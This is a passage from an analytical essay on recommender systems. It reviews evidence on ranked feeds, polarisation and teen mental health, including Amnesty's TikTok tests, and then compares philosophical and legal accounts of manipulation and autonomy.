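All of these experiments compare individuals, so, like a platform's own A/B tests, they miss any effect that reaches both groups. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook experiment could not detect changes in what people post. The friends of people in the chronological group also kept their ranked feeds, so ranking still influenced which posts those friends saw and reshared.

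One way to avoid this problem is to let participants affect one another in a small artificial system. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) had 1,534 Americans use a test site that listed ten news articles about the same event, by outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. Each participant clicked on one article and could then say that they would like or share it. Their responses changed the order of the articles for the next participant.

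The researchers compared two rankings. In the neutral one, each click added one point to an article's popularity, and everyone saw the same list. In the other, a click followed by a like or a share added 101 points, and the left, centre and right each had a separate list based only on that group's behaviour.

In an earlier round, people with strong views liked or shared an article after nearly half of their clicks, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists. At 50%, an average click in the second ranking is worth 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 points, and at 35% it is worth 36. The most partisan readers therefore have about 40% more influence per click over what everyone on their side sees next. Each place further up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so an article at the top got roughly twice as many clicks as it would have at the bottom.

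With the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. The effect varied by topic, and for climate change, for example, the increase in clicks on extreme articles was not significant.

The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show whether readers' opinions changed. It also introduced personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it can't separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, both had an effect, and personalisation had the larger one. The reward of 100 extra points is very large, although likes and shares on a real platform come from far more people. Still, the result shows how other people's behaviour can make moderates' reading more extreme even when the moderates' own tastes don't change.

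Something similar may explain a disagreement about X. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to the chronological feed did not affect polarisation, which they measured person by person. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead estimates that a chronological feed would make the debate as a whole less segregated. In this analysis, users engage less but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. The two findings can both be correct, because people may dislike the other party as much as before while the two sides' audiences overlap more. The second finding is a calculation, though, and nobody has yet tested it by moving a whole platform to a chronological feed.

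Experiments in which people leave a platform have found somewhat different political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation, and another in which leaving it before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving removes the followed accounts, the comments and the hours of use as well as the ranking, so these experiments can't isolate the ranking's effect.

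### Amnesty's test accounts on TikTok

Concern about rabbit holes has moved from politics on YouTube to mental health on TikTok, largely because of tests by Amnesty International. For its 2023 report *Driven into Darkness*, Amnesty and two partner organisations ran automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States who were interested in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half of the recommended videos were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as for accounts without that interest. When researchers ran accounts by hand and rewatched such videos, more than half of the videos in the feed were of this kind within 3 to 20 minutes.

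Amnesty repeated the manual test in France for *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), using three accounts set up for fictional 13-year-olds. Videos about sadness appeared within five minutes, before the researchers had signalled any preference. The researchers watched them, and within 15 to 20 minutes the feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive. Within 45 minutes, two of the accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

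TikTok replied that the 2025 test ignored how real people use the app. It also cited more than 50 safety settings for teenagers and said it removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone views them. TikTok is partly right about the test. A teenager who watches every sad video twice and nothing else for 20 minutes is unusual, and three accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens. But a depressed teenager might use the app in much this way, and she is the user a safety test should consider. The removal figure is also a weak answer, since many sad videos break no rule and the harm may come from seeing fifty in a row.

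The tests show that TikTok's recommender responded quickly to signs of interest in distressing material and did not reliably stop recommending it to accounts registered to children. They cannot show how many children receive such feeds or how watching them affects a child, and they do not show what a girl who already feels low would have found by searching.

Other tests with automated accounts have produced conflicting results. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reviews several. One found that TikTok shows users more of their own side's politics, while another found that it pushes even accounts that start out left-wing to the right. On YouTube's short videos, recommendations quickly moved away from two political disputes towards entertainment. The review also cites a finding that youth accounts on TikTok see as much harmful content as adult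 accounts. Results may differ because researchers train their accounts differently and platforms keep changing their algorithms. Each result therefore applies to a particular kind of simulated user at a particular time.

### Teenagers' mental health

Most research on teenagers and social media measures how long they use it, so it cannot separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else on a platform. Teenagers who spend more time on social media report more depression on average, but unhappy teenagers may also turn to their phones more. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not establish that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee did not conclude that social media was safe, and it called for more research and better design.

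Ferguson (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion. Across 27 experiments, most of which asked people to use social media less, the average effect on well-being was close to zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the analysis mixed breaks of a day or less with breaks of several weeks. During a very short break, people may mostly feel the discomfort of going without. Haidt and Rausch found that the longer breaks tended to improve well-being. Few participants in any of these experiments were under 18.

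Longer breaks do seem to help adults a little. In an experiment before the 2020 election, researchers paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users. These effects are at most half the size of the political shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also reports that using Facebook reduces well-being, though it increases political knowledge.

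Social comparison can do harm without any ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook only introduced its news feed in September 2006, so a ranked feed can't have caused much of this. A modern recommender could make the problem worse by choosing the most enviable photographs from thousands of strangers, but that claim needs its own evidence.

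The X experiment is one of the few that changed the ranking and also measured well-being. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on users' life satisfaction, even though switching it on increased engagement. The participants were adults with an average age of about 50, on a platform dominated by news and politics, so the result may not apply to a 14-year-old on TikTok. Ranking could also harm her indirectly, for example if a better-targeted feed kept her awake until two in the morning, although a gripping game could do the same.

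A small average effect can include serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose a feed made 2% of teenagers a full standard deviation more depressed and left the rest unaffected. Average depression would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for most of these experiments to detect, but in a country with five million teenagers, 100,000 would be much worse off. To detect this harm, an experiment would have to recruit many teenagers who were already vulnerable, and researchers could not ethically assign them to a feed expected to be harmful. Researchers could instead assign some of these teenagers to a feed expected to be safer and compare them with those who kept their usual feed.

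## When is a recommendation manipulation?

An experiment can show that a feed changed someone's mood or opinions, but a good documentary might have changed them just as much. Whether the feed manipulated her depends on how the influence worked, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about what to look for. Four cases help to bring out the differences:

- A booking site tells a traveller that a hotel has only one room left, although it has several.
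- The site lists another hotel first, under the words "picked for you", because the hotel has paid for the position.
- A video app keeps serving weight-loss videos to a young woman who lingers on them.
- A streaming service starts the next episode after ten seconds. It tells viewers about this autoplay feature, and they can switch it off.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her choice. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), the view that manipulation is hidden influence is the most influential one in the field.

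Unlike persuasion and coercion, manipulation is covert. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can weigh. A robber with a gun leaves his victim only one reasonable option, and the victim knows it. A manipulator leaves the options in place but interferes with how the other person chooses between them. He can do this by lying, since a false belief can make a bad decision look sensible. He can also play on emotions or on mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

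Susser and colleagues think platforms are well placed to manipulate people because their data can reveal when a particular person is vulnerable. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. An advertisement with a doctor's contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. But Susser and colleagues would call it manipulative if the doctor were a psychiatrist who advertised only to people the platform suspected were depressed, and only when they felt worst.

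They argue that the basic harm of manipulation is to a person's decision process, whatever the result. Manipulating someone for her own good therefore still harms her, although a large enough benefit, such as saving her life, could justify it.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can see manipulation coming and still succumb to it. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

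Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a customer who sees through a sales trick has not been manipulated. Whether a company manipulates people would then depend on how alert its customers are, and the obvious remedy would be to educate the public rather than restrain the company. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by treating a trick that the target notices as a failed attempt at manipulation. This answer covers the sales trick but not Zaire's case, because the advertisements influence her even though she understands them.

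In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) counts influence as manipulative if the influencer wants a particular response and does not care whether the method shows the other person any reasons for it. He calls this lack of concern "indifference" because his earlier term, "carelessness", misled people into picturing manipulators as lazy, when many of them plan with great care. He borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she cares only about what works.

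YouTube's "watch next" recommendations are clearly manipulative by Klenk's definition, because the system picks whatever best serves its goal, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch the video. But the same is true when it recommends a sourdough video that delights a keen baker. His definition therefore covers nearly everything an engagement-based recommender does, harmful or not.

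### Small effects on many people

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) discusses targeted advertising and recommenders together. It gives a sufficient condition for manipulation rather than a full definition. Influence is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose what advances her goals, for example by preying on her emotions, passing whims or biases. Benn and Lazar agree with Klenk that this can happen openly, since many mental weaknesses are just as powerful when people know about them. In their view, the manipulator wrongs the person both by undermining her autonomy and by treating her as a subordinate whose will he may override.

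However, Benn and Lazar doubt that manipulation of individuals is the main problem. They consider manipulation more serious the more often it succeeds and the worse the resulting choice is. Targeted advertisements rarely sway any one person, and probably have the least effect on important decisions. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also uses evidence on targeted advertising to challenge the idea that people have little or no control over such influence. Benn and Lazar find recommenders a more convincing case of manipulation than advertisements, but add that being addictive does not make a platform much more manipulative than a videogame.

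Their stronger objection is about power. Suppose a ranking changes one decision for every thousand users. Each user has little to complain about, but a company with 100 million users has changed 100,000 decisions, and the public has had no say in how it uses that power. Benn and Lazar call this a crisis of legitimacy. It could exist even if no single recommendation were manipulative, so it is a reason to regulate platforms however manipulation is defined. But it doesn't help much in deciding what, if anything, the app has done wrong to the young woman with the weight-loss videos.

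### Manipulation without a manipulator

Susser and colleagues' definition requires an intention. The false notice about the last room clearly meets this requirement, because somebody had to write or approve it. The weight-loss feed is harder to judge because a recommender has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Its designers may have wanted only growth, and perhaps nobody at the company thought about weight-loss videos.

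One option is to set a lower standard for intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, and that it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that maximises viewing time would fit this description if it learned that its feed traps some users and changed nothing, but not if it had no way of knowing.

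Klenk replaces the designer's intention with the design's function. If a website makes a subscription hard to cancel, that design has the function of locking customers in, whatever each designer intended. A recommender can likewise have the function of keeping people engaged. Facebook's former president Sean Parker has said that the company set out to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. Klenk notes that even when a company has such an intention, its link to what happened to any one user is tenuous.

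Carroll and colleagues instead define intent so that software can have it. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This does not require consciousness, and they stress that it does not relieve designers of responsibility. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more detailed test, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Suppose a recommender's videos make a viewer insecure. If its model predicts only how long she will watch the next video, the recommender probably did not intend this under Ashton's test, because it did not predict her insecurity. A system that plans ahead might meet the test, but engineers would have to look inside it to find out what it foresees.

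Another test is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, engineers could retrain the system on simulated users whose insecurity does not make them watch for longer. If it then stopped choosing videos that cause insecurity, that would suggest it had been choosing them because they made users insecure. The result would only be as reliable as the simulation, but the test does not require anyone to interpret the system's internal workings.

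How much intent matters depends on what the definition is for. Intent matters a great deal for blame, but the young woman sees the same videos whether or not anybody planned it. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional under financial law in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

### Four criteria and how to measure them

Carroll and colleagues identify four criteria that a definition of manipulation could use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how researchers could measure each one, but they do not settle on a definition.

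A system has an *incentive* to influence a user if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. If a path leads from the recommendations through the user's state of mind to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. In the weight-loss case, the path might run from the videos to insecurity to longer viewing. It is hard to know whether such a diagram is right, partly because moods, beliefs and preferences have no clear boundaries. An incentive alone does not show manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

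*Intent* would distinguish a pattern of behaviour from an accident. A recommender that shows one harmful video while gathering data may be covert and may even earn a reward, but it would be odd to say that it had manipulated the viewer. However, researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking users may not measure this reliably, because they can be wrong about how a feed works, and asking whether the app tried to influence them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also test how well users understand the system, for instance by asking them to predict what it will do, but a young woman could correctly predict that her feed will show more weight-loss videos without knowing why it shows them. It is also unclear what a person must be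 unaware of for the influence to count as covert, since she may know that an algorithm chose the video but not what the company trained it to maximise.

Judging *harm* requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared without the influence, so it raises the same problem of choosing a baseline as attempts to penalise preference shifts. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking later whether they approve of any change. This relies on users' own judgement, but a platform that earns money from their time has a conflict of interest. It may also be wrong to grant some requests, such as a request for more weight-loss videos from a woman with an eating disorder.

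Research on chatbots has a more convenient measure, the change in a person's beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses it to measure the effect of AI manipulation, which it defines as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Good arguments also change beliefs, so the measure works best when researchers have given the chatbot a hidden aim themselves. Researchers studying a commercial feed also need to find out whether the system has such an aim.

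Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she does not. Zaire fits neither description, because she has not agreed to the baby advertisements and nobody is forcing her to have a child.

### Decisions with legal consequences

In a chapter of the book edited by Genovesi and colleagues, the legal scholar Karina Grisse approaches manipulation through European civil law. She is concerned with private autonomy, the right of individuals to shape their legal relations, such as contracts, according to their own will. Anyone who sells something tries to influence the buyer, so only certain kinds of influence, such as threats and deception, are legally objectionable. Grisse calls influence "manipulation" only when it does not respect the other person's autonomy.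 She does not think recommending is manipulative in itself, since every shop has to decide what to put on display.

In her view, a recommendation becomes manipulative if it secretly depends on criteria the user would not expect. People assume that a result at the top of a list is relevant or good, so a secretly paid position misleads them. Disclosing the payment usually solves the problem.

Disclosing why an item is recommended does not remove the manipulation when a recommender targets someone at a vulnerable moment. Grisse's examples include offering overpriced cosmetics to insecure teenage girls, and advertising loans to people with money problems while they are reading the news. Telling a girl that she is being shown a mascara because she feels insecure does not make her less insecure. To remove the manipulation, the platform would also have to admit that it expects her mood to make her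 buy on impulse and accept the mascara's price, which no company is likely to do.

Grisse limits her concern to decisions with legal consequences. Choosing the next song on a subscription service has none, so in her view even a recommender that detects the listener's mood does not threaten private autonomy. This gives courts a fairly clear test, but it leaves out most of what worries people about social media feeds.

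### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies the five accounts to the four cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, because the sources mainly use other examples.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Benn and Lazar | Criteria of Carroll and colleagues | Grisse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "one room left" notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm depends on the booking | Yes |
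| Paid placement shown as a personal match | Yes | Yes | Probably | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm depends on the hotel | Yes |
| Weight-loss feed | Only if someone intends it | Yes | Yes, if it preys on her insecurity | Probably incentive; the others need testing | Only if it leads to a purchase or other contract |
| Disclosed autoplay | Probably not | Yes, if its purpose is longer viewing | Possibly | Incentive and intent; little covertness | No |

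The accounts largely agree about the first two cases, but they diverge when the facts change slightly. If the hotel really does have only one room left, the notice gives the traveller a good reason to hurry. Susser and colleagues do not regard purely informational nudges such as nutrition labels as manipulative, and Grisse accepts truthful "bestseller" labels even though people tend to follow the crowd. On Klenk's account, the notice is manipulative even though it is true if the site chose it only because it increased bookings in a test, and would have used an uninformative message that worked as well. Similarly, a "sponsored" label on the paid hotel would satisfy Grisse but not necessarily Klenk. His test seems less useful here, because the traveller has the information she needs whatever the site's motives.

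The weight-loss feed produces the most disagreement. The app treats the woman's lingering on videos as interest, but this is poor evidence of whether she wants to want them, as Brown argues about behavioural signals in general. For Susser and colleagues, the case resembles the psychiatrist's advertisements, though possibly nobody intended it. Benn and Lazar could call it both manipulative and serious. Their doubts about the effect on individuals rest largely on research into advertising, and a woman with an eating disorder who watches for hours has much more at stake than someone choosing a brand of shampoo.

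Grisse's account would cover the feed only once an advertisement for diet pills appeared between the videos, which would make the case similar to her cosmetics example. That limit makes sense for contract law, but it would be strange to call only the advertisement manipulative if the videos had put the woman in the mood that the advertisement exploits.

Whether autoplay is manipulative may depend on what the viewer knows. She may have read about the feature when she signed up but not be thinking about it at one in the morning. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing technology they use every day. She may also know that the next episode will start in ten seconds but not that the company chose ten seconds because a longer pause led more people to stop. Grisse notes that manipulators typically hide how an influence works but leave its trigger in plain view. For Benn and Lazar,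 even full knowledge might not be enough to protect her, because staying on the sofa is easier than getting up. Klenk would accept autoplay if the service had chosen it because viewers following a series have reason to want the next episode.

### Does the label cover all persuasive design?

Critics can object that "manipulation" stops being a useful term if it applies to everything that companies do to keep people watching or buying. Klenk concedes that a great many economic transactions count as manipulative on his account, because sellers do not generally aim to show buyers their reasons. Benn and Lazar observe that advertising in general treats exploiting biases as a virtue, so tailored messages are hardly unusual in exploiting them. Some systems are also useful only because they influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders mathematics exercises so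 that students learn more. This software would count as manipulative if all intentional influence did.

Klenk replies that calling an influence manipulative does not condemn it. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, and he suspects that this is usually fine. The reply is consistent, but a second theory then has to explain why the parent is justified and the booking site is not. Most people also take "manipulative" as an accusation. Klenk wrote in 2024 that a key challenge was still to avoid classifying too much as manipulative, and gave generative AI systems as his example.

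Susser and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, excluding advertising that simply informs people who are looking for a product. They also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, with an influence being more manipulative the less its target understands it. This idea fits platforms well. A service can shorten its autoplay countdown from ten seconds to three, and it would be arbitrary to say that manipulation begins at six, although a regulator who wants to ban a practice still has to set a threshold.

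Grisse finds it useful to ask, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein does, whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity to reflect. Wearing perfume on a date does not appeal to reason, but few people would call it manipulative. Critics object that "sufficiently" merely restates the problem. The word does leave the hard judgement to whoever applies the test, but it also lets them consider the relationship between the two parties and what each can expect of the other.

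If manipulation always requires a human intention, a company could let software discover each user's weak points and avoid being accused of it by never looking at what the software found. That is a good reason not to require intention in rules meant to prevent harm, even if courts require it before punishing anyone. Carroll and colleagues favour precautions even without an agreed definition, since platforms can already reduce the incentives for manipulation and make their systems easier to understand.

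Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, question whether manipulation always undermines autonomy. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that prompts her to examine her goals and set aside social expectations. She ends up dropping several old friends to train for a triathlon, and fully endorses the change. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her even though she is autonomous. The example is not entirely convincing, because an app that openly helps someone reflect seems more like a persuasive friend than a manipulator. But if they are right, researchers who show that a feed is manipulative would still need separate evidence that its users have lost any autonomy.

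## What does respect for a user's autonomy require?

In Klenk and Hancock's example, Cordula drops her friends at an app's prompting and fully endorses the change, so it is hard to say what she has lost. The answer depends on what self-government means, which philosophers dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) distinguish between whether a person really governs her own choices and whether others treat her as entitled to do so. A company that runs misleading advertisements fails to respect its users' autonomy even if experienced users see through them and choose as they would have anyway.

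### Three tests

According to one family of theories, a person is autonomous when she endorses the desires that move her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) lists several accounts of what endorsing a desire involves: having a second-order desire for it, judging that the action is worth doing, or having a long-term plan that it fits. A recommender passes this endorsement test if the user would, on reflection, endorse the desires it caters to. The test makes the user the final judge, but it ignores how she came to endorse those desires. An addict who does not object to his addiction counts as autonomous, and so would a man whose feed has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, as long as he is now glad of it.

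A second family of theories adds that the user must be able to recognise good reasons for and against what she is doing, and to act on them. Suppose she is watching videos at midnight and remembers that she has an exam at nine. If that thought could get her to close the app, she is still in control, even if she decides to watch one more. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which reasons are good. A milder version requires only that she can examine her motives in the light of her own beliefs and change them, so she can be autonomous even when she is mistaken. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that psychologists have found people respond to reasons inconsistently even in good conditions. A theory that demanded too much responsiveness would count hardly anyone as autonomous, including people who don't use recommender systems.

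According to relational theories, developed mainly by feminist philosophers, autonomy also depends on other people's power over a person and on the conditions in which she formed her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Marina Oshana's view that autonomy requires actual power over the choices that shape one's life, and Susan Brison's suggestion that it requires a wide enough range of significant options. For a recommender, the relevant questions are how much control the user has over the feed and how hard it would be for her to leave.

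The same entry includes Paul Benson's example of a college student who does well and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body. Suppose she also watches beauty videos every evening. She wants to want them, so she passes the endorsement test, and she would close the app for an exam, so she may pass the second test. A relational theorist would ask whether she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards without noticing, and whether she could avoid the videos without leaving the app that all her friends use.

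These questions identify something the other tests miss, but asking them can be condescending. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women who live under restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", since such women may know exactly what they lose by following the customs and still see benefits. The student could say much the same about watching make-up tutorials. The relational test is easier to defend when it concerns the platform's power, because critics can object to a company's control over her feed without claiming to know better than she does what she should like.

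### When does a recommendation help someone reason?

In another chapter of the book edited by Genovesi and colleagues, the philosopher Marius Bartmann starts from Richard Hare's point that calling something good implies a standard. A car dealer who says "take this one, it's good" may mean that the car is fast, that it uses little fuel or that it earns him a large commission. The buyer cannot weigh his advice until she knows which he means. If he means fuel use and she cares about that, she can make his reason her own. She can also check his advice, because any other car that used as little fuel would deserve the same praise, other things being equal.

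Bartmann concludes that people can fit a recommendation into their own reasoning only if they can identify the reason behind it. Someone who follows a recommendation without knowing the reason for it does not fully understand her own decision. He calls this self-alienation and thinks it can happen even when the recommender's makers mean well.

Recommenders are often classed as digital nudging, the use of interface design to guide what people do online. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's original theory, a nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, and it is meant to benefit the person nudged. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level. Online, the payment app Square made tipping the default, so customers had to opt out. Bartmann accepts the label in a broad sense but points out that the cafeteria's customers can still see the cake, whereas nobody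 can look through millions of videos, so in practice a recommender determines what the options are. He does not object to this narrowing, since it is what people want a recommender for.

Bartmann objects to influence that the user cannot see. A recipe app might detect a woman's taste for unhealthy food and quietly highlight healthier dishes. She would eat and feel better but never find out why. Defenders of nudging reply that no way of ordering the dishes is neutral, so the app may as well use one that helps her. Bartmann answers that this makes the designers responsible for the order but does not entitle them to change it as they like. If the app told her what it was doing, or let her switch the feature on, it would be helping her to carry out her own decision.

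Most existing explanations do not meet this standard. A user who sees "Because you watched" a certain film cannot tell whether the system matched the genre, the director or the lead actor. "Others also liked" is even less informative, because the user doesn't know who the others are or why they liked the item.

This requirement seems right for advice that people rely on, but too strict for items they can judge themselves. A woman who reads the first pages of a recommended novel and buys it because she likes the prose knows why she bought it. She may not know why the site showed it to her, just as she would not know why someone had left a copy on a train seat. Bartmann replies that a different filter would have given her different novels to choose from. That matters a good deal over hundreds of recommendations, but the objection concerns her range of options, not her reasoning.

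A recommendation comes closer to replacing a user's reasoning when she chooses it because of its position. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* analyses a nudge as a feature of the environment that enables people to decide by a mental shortcut, and connects this to the worry that nudging undermines their ability to reason well. The Reddit users who picked top-ranked posts more often, without rating them any better, fit this account. A traveller who books the first hotel on the list because "it's probably the best match" is reasoning, but she is using the rank as evidence, so she needs to know what the site ranks by.

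### Out of line with oneself

Explaining a feed to a user won't help if she already understands it and still wishes she did not watch it. Brown treats her problem as one of authenticity, which in his account involves at least acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself well enough to know which those are. He describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. Nobody forces her to go to the office, but when she goes she is not acting on desires she endorses, and she has to notice that this is why she is unhappy before she can change it.

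On this account, if Brown is right that behaviour-based feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, they also make people less authentic. Brown's claim needs an extra premise, because a system that has no information about a user's second-order desires will sometimes satisfy them by luck. It will regularly frustrate them only if the things she would rather not want are also the things that hold her attention best. That is plausible for gossip and outrage but much less so for piano lessons, so the argument applies to some feeds far more than to others.

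A false picture of the user can cause harm that better data would prevent, as one of Brown's cases suggests. Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her relatives. But the platform may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she has tried to overcome a conservative side she never had.

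An accurate picture of a user can also do harm. Facebook's reported ability to detect when teenagers felt useless would be dangerous because it worked. A feed can correctly predict that a man will click on the celebrity gossip he is trying to give up. Even if the platform knew about his second-order desire to stop, it could use that knowledge either to hold the gossip back or to send it when his resolve was weakest.

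A recommender's profile of a user can also start out false and become true. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe how a recommender assigns people to categories and then keeps showing them matching content, until someone with a passing interest comes to see herself as a devoted fan of a genre or a member of a group. Anyone who checked the profile then would find it accurate.

The same process can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle warns against letting algorithms settle such questions, as when someone concludes from his wristband's analysis of his voice that he is angry. Brown replies that House did not defer to the recommendations, but answered for herself the question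 they raised. Whether a case is good or bad therefore depends not only on the accuracy of the platform's picture of the user, but also on what the platform does with that picture and whether the user can see and dispute it.

### The case that recommenders extend autonomy

House's story is part of a wider case for recommenders. Bonicalzi and colleagues, although mostly critical, stress that nobody's choices are free from outside influence, so influence alone does not reduce autonomy. People have limited time and attention, and a system that removes irrelevant options may help them choose more in line with their own goals.

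A recommender can save a user a great deal of time. Suppose one song in 1,000 would suit a listener and she needs 30 seconds to judge each. If she sampled songs at random, she would need more than eight hours on average to find one she liked. If a recommender raises the rate to one in 20, she needs ten minutes. Without it she would probably never hear the song, and she cannot choose something she does not know exists. A recommender can also support her reasoning by steering her towards trustworthy sources, since a sensible person relies on experts for much of what she believes. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, agree that recommenders could help people focus on what matters, but think that current designs tend to get in the way.

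Defenders can add that a recommendation is only a suggestion, which anyone can ignore. This is true of a row of books underneath a shopping basket, but less true of TikTok, which, as Bonicalzi and colleagues point out, immerses users in a stream of videos they have not directly chosen. A user has to see a video before she can reject it, and swiping it away brings up another recommendation, so she can avoid the recommender only by closing the app.

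Slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) cite a 2018 report that recommendations drive over 70% of viewing time on YouTube. Viewers may have welcomed those recommendations, so the figure doesn't show that they were unable to ignore them. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept screen-time limits, which is better evidence that feeds are hard to ignore.

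*Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) questions the search-cost argument on different grounds. It accepts that too much information can harm people but argues that abundant online spaces also offer "spontaneous freedom". Wandering through a second-hand bookshop, for example, can have value beyond finding a book efficiently. The search-cost argument is strong for a recommender that people consult with a purpose, but much weaker for one that starts playing videos when they open an app to answer a message.

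### What designers would have to provide

Explanations matter most if autonomy depends on reasons. Brown argues that "users like you enjoyed this" is worthless unless the user learns what "like you" means. If Farah had known that "like you" referred to her neighbourhood, she would not have drawn conclusions about her character. However, Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that a user-friendly explanation of a complicated model may be satisfying but misdescribe what the system did. A true explanation can also expose private information. If a message says that a user often watches videos popular with gay people, it could suggest to whoever is sitting next to her that she is gay.

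Real alternatives matter most on a relational view. *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy* (2024) holds that the ability to evaluate one's own preferences develops properly only with a wide and meaningful range of options. Two feeds that one company has tuned for the same objective hardly provide such a range. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", independent services that would curate a user's feed in place of the platform's ranking. A coalition of universities, for example, could offer a filter that certifies which sources are reliable. Unlike extra settings, middleware would shift some power away from the company, though users would still have to make the effort to choose a service.

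*Easy exit* covers leaving a pattern of recommendations as well as leaving the platform. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposes a measure called "barrier-to-exit", which estimates how much effort a user must make before the system recognises that her preferences have changed. Suppose a simple recommender looks at the last 200 videos a woman watched, 60% of which were about weight loss, and keeps recommending such videos until their share falls below 10%. If the weight-loss videos were spread evenly through her history, she would have to watch about 167 videos on other subjects before the recommendations stopped. If the recommender looked at only the last 20 videos, she would have to watch about 17.

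However, a feed with a shorter memory, which lets people leave a topic quickly, can also draw them in quickly, as Amnesty's researchers found with sad videos on TikTok. If she watched eight weight-loss videos on one bad evening, they would make up 40% of a 20-video record but only 4% of a 200-video one. Designers could avoid this trade-off by giving one clear request to stop more weight than many views.

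### Chosen feeds and imposed diversity

*Varied exposure* is the demand most likely to clash with the others. Machidon wants recommenders to offer more diversity and more user control, but a user with full control can remove the diversity. Brown sees this problem in House's case, because if she had specified exactly what she wanted to hear, no service would have offered her the playlist that made her think.

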